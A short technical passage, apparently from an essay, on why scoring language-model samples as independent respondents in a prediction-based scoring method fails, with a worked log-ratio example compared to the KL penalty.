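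Language models do not fit these assumptions well. A thousand samples from one policy are not a thousand respondents, because they share the same training and errors. If a developer treats them as respondents anyway and uses the reference's probabilities as the predictions, a policy that names T 60 percent of the time scores ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.40, on the first term. This is the same log-ratio that appears in the KL penalty, but here it counts as a reward. A policy that named L 60 percent of the time would also score 6.40 on this term.

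Models from different developers, trained on different data, would come closer to what the method needs. But their training data would still include mostly the same textbooks, which would give F an advantage. T could win only if some of the models had learned of the new work and predicted that the others hadn't.
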